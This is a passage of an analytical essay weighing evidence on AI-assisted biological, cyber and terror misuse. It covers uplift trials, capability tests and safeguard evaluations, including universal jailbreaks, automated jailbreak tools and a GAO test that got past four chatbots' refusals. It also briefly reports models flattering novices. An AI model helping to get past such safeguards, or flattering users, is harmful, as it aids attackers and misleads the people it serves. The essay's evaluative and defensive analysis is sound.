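*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early RAND trial that used models from the summer of 2023. RAND asked 15 small teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks, and experts then rated each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale.

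The teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average than the internet-only teams, according to AI CERTs, a company that offers training in AI. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Teams using one of the two models scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams using the other scored 0.56 points lower. A team that specialised in getting past models' safeguards scored highest. Refusals may therefore have held the others back, though one team is too few to show it. DailyAI reported that no team produced a workable plan.

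RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. With so few teams, only a large change would have been measurable. If the p-value came from an ordinary two-sided test, the scores were compatible with an effect anywhere from a loss of about one point to a gain of nearly one point.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to answer five questions covering the stages of an attack from the first idea to release. Outside experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

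GPT-4 raised the biologists' average scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' by 0.25 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, but OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could have detected only very large effects. With 25 people in each group, an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain that puts the average person with AI ahead of nearly 80% of those without it, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller gain. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI had used the wrong statistics and that standard tests would have found the gains significant.

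The biologists may have gained more because they knew what to ask. However, OpenAI gave only the biologists a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the trial cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals.

Walsh (2024) suggested in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both organisations might have overstated their results. RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, but it had tested only planning. Mouton himself warned that future models might close the knowledge gap that the 2023 models could not.

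### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial tested the models' usefulness more than their safeguards.

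All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group. Both groups then worked on their own in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could read online forums but not post questions. Participants submitted samples under code names, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups so that the assessors could not tell who had used AI.

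The trial had five tasks. In the first, participants had to measure small amounts of liquid accurately, and in the last, they measured the amount of a genetic molecule in a sample. The other three were the core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The preregistered outcome was success at all three.

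| Task | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring the genetic molecule | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
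| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better, and the interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. Four people with AI and five without completed the core tasks. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, but every interval includes 1, so no difference is statistically significant.

The AI group did make faster progress. Its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI and 62.5% of those without it succeeded at growing cells, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues reported a dozen such comparisons without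 adjusting for their number, so one significant result is weak evidence.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had AI became less confident that it was helping them, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. They needed about 75 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large, which is called the trial's statistical power. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they had expected, and so few people finished that even a big difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

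Five people in the control group completed the core tasks. The AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result under the test that Hong and colleagues used. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. Detecting a doubling with 90% power would take about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

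Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. That estimate is for a single task, and the estimate for the core sequence is 1.32. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a preregistered result.

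AI therefore probably gave these novices a modest advantage, but it may have given them none. The trial is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. Righetti, one of its senior authors, had imagined a laboratory trial in which AI raised the success rate elevenfold, and the actual trial found nothing close to that. If AI made everyone in his model 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 0.21%, a change too small to detect in a count of attacks.

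### Unskilled hands or inadequate advice?

On computer tasks, models of the same generation helped novices far more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so part of the trial was not randomised.

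The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which the laboratory participants could also use. Much the same AI therefore helped people a great deal with on-screen tasks but little, if at all, with completing laboratory work. That supports the bottleneck explanation. But a novice can do well on a written question by copying the chatbot's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did, so some novices were making the models' answers worse.

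The laboratory results fit the bottleneck explanation less well when broken down by task. AI helped most clearly with growing cells, which people usually learn from an experienced colleague. If physical skill were the main obstacle, AI should have helped least with that task. It did not improve success at assembling DNA, for which participants needed the right sequences and materials, and the models often gave them wrong ones. A better model might not make those mistakes, which gives some support to the not-yet explanation.

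More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a similar result from a 2024 pilot with eight people. Everyone did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, with or without Claude, and Anthropic found no sign of uplift. Beginners can evidently pick up some tacit knowledge alone. Even so, 144 of the 153 people in the larger trial did not complete the core tasks, although someone else had bought the equipment and chosen the project.

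Most novices using 2025 models may therefore have failed because they lacked skills that no advice can replace, or because the advice wasn't good enough. Repeating the trial with much stronger models could show which, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. The trial is also a limited test of Amodei's forecast that AI could fill in all the missing pieces between July 2025 and July 2026, because it used the models available at the start of that period.

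### Newer models and more skilled users

Developers have repeated planning trials with later models, and some results have changed. In 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People using Claude 4 models without safeguards scored on average 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Sonnet 4, as people using only the internet. Their plans also had substantially fewer critical failures.

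Anthropic contrasts this with RAND's trial, which found no effect, and attributes the change to better models. That is plausible, and it would support the not-yet explanation as far as planning is concerned. But RAND's teams had to deal with refusals, and the two trials used different tasks and scoring. Trials like Anthropic's have also been very small, with eight to ten participants according to Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic was also testing its own product, although finding it dangerous brings the company extra costs as well as attention.

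Amazon tested an unreleased model on far more people and got a different result for biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The plans had to aim for at least 100 casualties, except in the nuclear scenario, which was about smuggling material. Some participants had only the internet, some had AI from the start, and others planned without AI on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

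Amazon counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and no measure met it for biological plans. After further safety training and stronger filters, Amazon retested the model and found that it no longer exceeded the limits.

This is better evidence than RAND's that an AI model can fail to help much with biological planning. It does not show that the effect was zero, because a moderate improvement could miss such a strict standard. It also does not contradict Anthropic's result, because the companies tested different models on different tasks. Results for one model or one kind of weapon should therefore not be generalized to all AI.

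All these participants were non-experts, and people with training may gain more. In 2026, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates for its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. In a trial with 33 participants, the average score was significantly higher with AI (0.64 out of 1) than with the internet alone (0.37), but even the best plans were not fully viable. According to Transformer, tests of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that models generally speed up experts' research but confuse novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement.

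A small improvement for people who already have laboratory skills could add more risk than a large one for beginners who still fail. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of whether AI helps trained biologists with this kind of work. Such trials are expensive and slow, and Transformer questions whether companies racing each other will do them carefully enough.

There is little evidence on how much it would help to train people in using AI, as opposed to training them in biology. In the large laboratory trial, people who used AI more or had more experience with it were not clearly more successful at growing cells. But the training lasted only four hours, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a chatbot to examine. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial who did worse than the models alone also had room to improve. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real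 biological laboratory (2025)* reports a pilot that compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone. The pilot was too small for statistically significant results, but the paper suggests that watching people work with AI is useful for understanding how it helps them.

### What the trials leave out

The laboratory participants had at most 156 hours and were not allowed to study the tasks at home, but a determined attacker could continue for a year. With more time, the AI group's lead in the early steps might have led to more completed projects, or the internet group might have caught up. An eight-week trial cannot show how much AI would help people willing to work for at least a year, who accounted for most of the expected success in the survey that Righetti used.

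Success was concentrated in a few people even within the eight weeks. In the internet-only group, five of the nine people who produced the virus also assembled the DNA correctly, three times the rate for the whole group. If attackers are unusually capable, the average novice's result understates what they could do, with or without AI.

An attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and kept the tasks separate, using unrelated harmless materials so that nobody would produce anything dangerous. The completion rates are therefore a poor estimate of how many people could make a weapon. The estimate of uplift could also be too high or too low, because AI might help a lot with buying equipment or not at all.

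Most trials test people working alone. RAND's teams could divide the work, as Aum Shinrikyo did, but nobody has tested teams of novices in a laboratory on this scale. AI might help a team less than it helps a person working alone, because someone who is good at growing cells and someone who understands DNA could teach each other. Or it might help a team more, by replacing a specialist the team could not recruit.

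The volunteers were paid an hourly wage and a completion bonus, so their motives differ from an attacker's. Attackers may be more driven, but they may also be frightened, disorganised or more interested in violence than in months of careful work, and they have to hide what they are doing. The internet-only group could not ask anyone for help. This makes it a fair comparison for an attacker too afraid of discovery to ask, but the comparison may overstate how much a chatbot adds for someone with a trusted friend who knows biology.

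## Capability tests: were the warned-of abilities there yet?

The laboratory trial tested models from a single summer, but warnings about AI misuse go back to 2019, when the best systems could do far less. The not-yet explanation depends on when AI systems first had the abilities that people warned about, because only the absence of catastrophes since then is evidence about whether the warnings were right.

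### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and held back the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, spam, and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information such as passwords). The list does not include weapons or attacks on infrastructure. OpenAI was not predicting a catastrophe, so people are wrong to cite GPT-2 as an early false alarm about one.

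GPT-2 was too weak to help with a catastrophe. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write a coherent page, but it usually needed a few tries. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages, from a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019 to the full one, with 1.5 billion, in November. This gave researchers time to study the risks and benefits of each size before the next came out, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had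 selected some of the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". For the nine months covered by that finding, the public had only the smaller versions, though by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies. The company admitted that it could not know of every threat. It also expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent, so it was already suggesting that the technology was not yet good enough for widespread misuse.

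That explanation turned out to be right for propaganda. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had removed accounts that used Claude for influence operations, including three aligned with the Iranian state. The operators used Claude to write content and make posts look as if they came from independent news sources, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. OpenAI feared something very similar in 2019, but it happened with far better models. The lack of misuse in GPT-2's first months was therefore a poor guide to later years. However, propaganda is much easier than building a weapon, and these campaigns were nowhere near the threshold for a misuse catastrophe.

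Some people thought at the time that OpenAI was making too much of GPT-2. Oren Etzioni, whose research institute also released a text generator in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. By his account, OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually partly to prepare for more dangerous models.

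### Biology: from expert knowledge to possible help with weapons

SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Its questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and many include images. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and outperformed 94% of the experts. According to Anthropic, Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year.

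The test covers an important part of what beginners lack, because people usually get troubleshooting advice from experienced colleagues. However, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another model's results on the text-only questions, notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The novices in the large laboratory trial could use o3, but few finished the core tasks.

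In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include measures to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific or technical background who tried to develop such weapons, but it had not established that the model could give dangerous help.

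OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Because both companies' designations were precautions, they are good evidence that the companies' tests had stopped being reassuring, but weaker evidence that a beginner could now make a weapon.

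Anthropic has since set two thresholds for this danger. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was "not yet" able to help well-resourced groups produce such new weapons.

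As of September 2026, Anthropic still counted Claude Opus 5.5 as passing CB-1, as a precaution, but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 was about as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" as able to help with known weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had written about Claude Mythos 5.1, another model released that month, that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1. It was more confident about CB-2, because experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on the abstracts of papers, and made scientific errors that users outside the field did not notice.

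A misuse catastrophe does not require a new weapon. Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, which German chemists discovered in the 1930s. CB-1 is therefore the more important threshold for explaining why no catastrophe has occurred, but the evidence about it is less certain.

Anthropic has published some evidence from actual use. CBS News reported that the company had found five cases of working scientists using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic called these cases "evidence of capability", but said it could not assert that the scientists intended harm. Because the scientists were already trained, their cases cannot show whether a model makes up for a beginner's lack of skill.

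### Hacking: from beginners' exercises to a whole network

The hacking series is easier to interpret, because a computer can run the whole task and record whether the AI succeeded. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level exercises. Before April 2025, none could complete the expert-level ones.

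These exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete a 32-step attack that ends with stealing sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

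The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in three of ten attempts. Two companies therefore had models with this ability within weeks of its first appearance.

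AISI's simulation is easier than many real attacks. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The result shows that an AI can attack a small, weakly defended company by itself once someone has given it network access. AISI said it could not be sure how Mythos Preview would do against a well-defended company.

OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra concerns harder targets. A model reaches "Critical", the company's level above High for hacking, if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

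On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced, as a precaution, that the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. The second announcement was a positive finding, unlike the biology designations of 2025.

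Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

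These results are strong, but they come from the model's developer, and they measure break-ins, not damage. Taking over a browser is still far from causing a billion dollars of losses. OpenAI also limited who could use these abilities. It released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed, but only a small group of testers initially had access for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security.

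### How much of the quiet period counts

The table covers the period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to early December 2026. The last column uses the rule of three to calculate, from the time since each ability appeared, the highest yearly rate of catastrophes consistent with none having occurred.

| Ability | First dated sign | Basis | Time before it | Time since | Highest yearly rate allowed |
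|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating most experts on virology questions | April 2025 | Test result | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | 1.9 |
| Significant help with known biological or chemical weapons | May 2025 | Precaution | 2.2 years | 1.5 years | 2 |
| Attacking an undefended network alone | April 2026 | Test result | 3.1 years | 8 months | 4.5 |
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems | September 2026 | Company's finding | 3.5 years | 3 months | 12 |
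| Replacing scarce experts in making new weapons | Not reached by Opus 5.5 | Company's finding | All 3.7 years | None | No limit |

Counting from the GPT-2 announcement in 2019 extends the quiet period to 7.8 years, but most of the added years are irrelevant. About 6.3 years had passed before Anthropic first took precautions over known weapons, and about 7.1 before a model completed AISI's simulated attack. Models' lack of the warned-of abilities therefore easily explains most of the quiet period. It is a much less complete explanation for biology since mid-2025, if the precautionary designations were right.

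Eighteen months is also a short time to expect a rare event to happen. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic in a world with more capable AI goes up to 12.75%. Even at that rate, the chance of no epidemic since May 2025 would be 82%.

The dates are open to argument. Brent and McKelvey think that models from mid-2024 could already guide someone towards a biological weapon. If they are right, the relevant period is nearly two and a half years without a catastrophe, and the highest rate consistent with that record falls to about 1.3 a year. Someone who accepts only laboratory success as evidence would say that the relevant period has not begun, since the volunteers with mid-2025 models completed the core tasks no more often than those without. Models also gain abilities gradually, and a trained biologist could use a model that would be no help to a beginner.

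Attackers may have had even less time to use an ability, because developers run these tests with safeguards off. Opus 4 was released with its extra protections already in place, and few people could use Astra's full hacking abilities. Most would-be attackers might have gained access to such help later than the date in the table, or might still not have it.

Hacking ability has grown so fast that even the first half of 2025 is a poor guide to what models can do now. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI cautions that the trend is not a forecast and that its longest tasks are too few and too easy to measure the newest models well. Still, averaging the danger over all the years since GPT-4 will badly understate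 current ability.

### Did the abilities arrive when people said they would?

It would be fairer to call Amodei's forecast that AI could fill in all the missing pieces of biological weapons production unproven than right or wrong. The timing looks good, since Anthropic took its first precautions over Opus 4 two months before the forecast period began. But in September 2026 Anthropic was still unsure whether any model gave even significant help, which is less than filling in all the missing pieces.

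Amodei also has a conflict of interest, since he runs the company whose tests are the main evidence on his forecast. SecureBio's test is independent of the company but covers only knowledge. AISI's network tests are better evidence on hacking because a government body ran them on models from several developers.

The explanation that AI models are not yet capable enough never applied to ordinary bombs, and it is becoming less plausible for hacking. A model that completes a simulated intrusion might still fail against real defenders, but AI agents broke into real corporate and government systems during 2026, so that possibility is a weak reason to expect safety.

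### Can "not yet" be repeated for ever?

Sceptics can reasonably complain that the not-yet explanation fits any number of years without a catastrophe. After each quiet year, its supporters can say that the next model will be the dangerous one. They could have said so after GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4, and they will be able to say so again in 2030. The explanation therefore doesn't help predict when the quiet will end, and forecasters can easily use it to excuse a failed prediction.

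In 2024, AI could not yet break through a whole company network by itself. By April 2026, AISI's hacking tests showed that it could, at least when the network was undefended. Inability therefore won't explain a lack of AI-run attacks on such networks in 2027.

Supporters of the predictions can postpone them more easily in biology. A company can say for years that it cannot rule out an ability, and only a very reassuring trial would prove it wrong. It can also change the threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes to its safety policy since February. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the earlier threshold was about helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the updated one requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout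 the development of a new weapon.

Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but replacing a world-leading specialist seems harder than assisting a team that already has experts, so a model that falls short of the new wording might have met the old one. The "no" for Opus 5.5 in September is therefore not strictly comparable with the "not yet" for Opus 4.6 in February. OpenAI's assessments against its Critical threshold are easier to compare, because the company gave the same two conditions when it first suspected Astra might meet the threshold and when it made its finding.

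Making a test harder once models have passed it is reasonable, as long as nobody uses the new test to deny that they passed the old one. After models completed AISI's undefended networks, AISI could no longer use those networks to tell which model was better, and it began work on versions with active defences.

A claim that AI cannot do something yet is testable only if it specifies the ability, a test and a deadline. "AI will help terrorists" doesn't specify an ability. A better version would be that, by the end of 2027, novices with the best available model will complete the three core tasks of the laboratory trial at least twice as often as novices with only the internet. If a large enough trial found no such gain by then, the forecast would have been wrong, regardless of what the next model was expected to do.

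Amodei's testimony described an ability and gave a deadline but no test, so people can still argue about it months after the deadline passed. Casper's remark about Christmas 2026 is easier to test because he named two models whose hacking skills a downloadable one might match, and AISI's simulated networks could be used to compare them. But he said only that this "might" happen, so he would not be wrong if no such model appeared.

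The test also has to be practical to repeat. In its outside review of Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 fell below CB-2, MCNAIR noted that the decision depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The group knew of no new automated test for that threshold since May 2026. Slow tests that require scarce experts are likely to fall behind when a company releases several models in one autumn.

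If missing ability is the only thing that has prevented catastrophes, they should be expected once the ability exists and attackers can get it. For example, if models as capable as Opus 4 caused an average of one catastrophe a year, there would be only a 5% chance of none between May 2025 and May 2028.

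## Evidence on whether safeguards stop misuse

Developers can try to keep most people from using a model's dangerous abilities. People who say that these safeguards work may mean that they block dangerous requests, that they delay or weaken dangerous projects, or that they have prevented a misuse catastrophe that would otherwise have happened by now. Delaying or weakening a project is harder than blocking a request, because a person who is refused can try again or go elsewhere. Strong evidence that safeguards block requests can be no evidence that they have prevented a catastrophe.

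### Refusal training and classifiers

Refusal training changes the model itself by rewarding it for declining harmful requests, so that it learns to decline similar ones. Some developers also train models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. The dangerous knowledge usually remains in the model, though, and the model has to infer who is asking and why from the conversation alone.

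In the trial that gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could have dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. This suggests that refusals covered little of what a beginner would need to learn first, though it does not mean the models would have helped them make a weapon.

Classifiers are separate from the model, so developers can update them without retraining it. But each classifier covers only the subjects it was built for. Anthropic, for example, only recently added classifiers for powerful explosives and weapons development.

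Developers also have to decide how strict a classifier should be. Suppose ten in every million biology questions are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless questions for every ten dangerous ones. A company that wants scientists as customers will therefore let many doubtful questions through.

### How hard the safeguards are to break

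AISI, which ran the simulated network attacks, also tests safeguards by having its staff pose as attackers. They look for a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says they found one for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

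However, finding these attacks had become much harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to break those of another system released six months later. AISI expected a novice to take far longer.

Seven hours is less than 5% of the 156 hours that volunteers had in the laboratory trial. An expert at breaking safeguards would therefore lose little time on a project that lasted months. Most would-be attackers don't have that expertise, and might spend weeks trying, give up, or attract attention before they succeed. The increase from minutes to hours is good evidence that safeguards can delay people, but it doesn't show how many people they have delayed.

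The protection that safeguards provide may not last. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers had a tool like that, the hours an expert needs to jailbreak a system would no longer be a good measure of how well it is protected.

Progress has also been uneven. AISI found that safeguards were usually easier to break for subjects other than biology, and that basic attacks still worked on some very recent systems. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

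An independent comparison in July 2026 found the same unevenness. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, describes a test of four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and estimated the cost of finding one. It found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost an attacker more than $14,000. A universal attack on either of the other two models cost less than $300 to find. FAR.AI cautions that its results for the two stronger models cover only the attacks it tried.

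An attacker who started with a strong model and moved on after each failure would reach a weak one by the third model at the latest. FAR.AI argues that because attackers can switch models like this, the security of the whole industry depends greatly on its weakest models. This is true for persistent attackers, but some people may stop after one refusal, and a well-protected model is useful against them even if a weaker one is available. Nobody seems to have measured how many dangerous people are in each group.

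### The Government Accountability Office test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four of the most widely used chatbots in spring 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that in under 12 hours, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

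According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, GAO tested each of the four chatbots once, on a randomly assigned scenario. Investigators asked two for help with a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two for help with an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. Safeguards on all four responded by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them every time.

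GAO's investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. They checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* lists some mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date with no event scheduled. GAO did not test every instruction, and said a real attack's success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the chatbots gave.

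All four companies replied that their products had improved since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that the paid American accounts GAO used pose less risk than free or foreign ones, and that its moderation takes this into account. OpenAI objected that GAO had not always separated ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. It also ran the requests behind 325 responses through its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals, but nobody outside the company verified this.

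According to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Its main objection was that GAO made no comparison with people working without AI, so it did not measure how much the AI helped.

That objection is sound. GAO says the information was not new, and that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. But no second team tried the same task with only the internet, so GAO did not measure the "weeks or months" in the test. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be worth making, but replied that its investigation had not set out to find how much time the chatbots save. The test therefore adds little to what is known about the marginal risk of AI.

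GAO's test is better evidence about safeguards, but it included only four attempts, all successful. Investigators with a 47% chance of success with each chatbot would still succeed with all four about 5% of the time, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly 100%. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the companies.

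The test also shows that the share of blocked requests is a poor measure of whether safeguards stop misuse, because a person who can keep asking needs only a few of the right answers. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, GAO's Kevin Walsh recalls one company's analysis of more than 300 of the investigators' prompts. The model gave harmless answers to about a third, refused a third, and steered the rest towards something less harmful. OpenAI identified only three responses that fell short of its policies, which would be less than 1% of the 325 it reviewed, but the investigators still got what they wanted.

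### Account monitoring and bans

Refusals and classifiers mostly deal with one conversation at a time, whereas monitoring can find patterns across many. Automated systems flag suspicious accounts, and the company's investigators can then ban the user, warn other companies or inform the authorities. This takes time, and one company suspended a GAO account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of GAO's chat histories, but GAO could not tell whether these were safety measures or errors.

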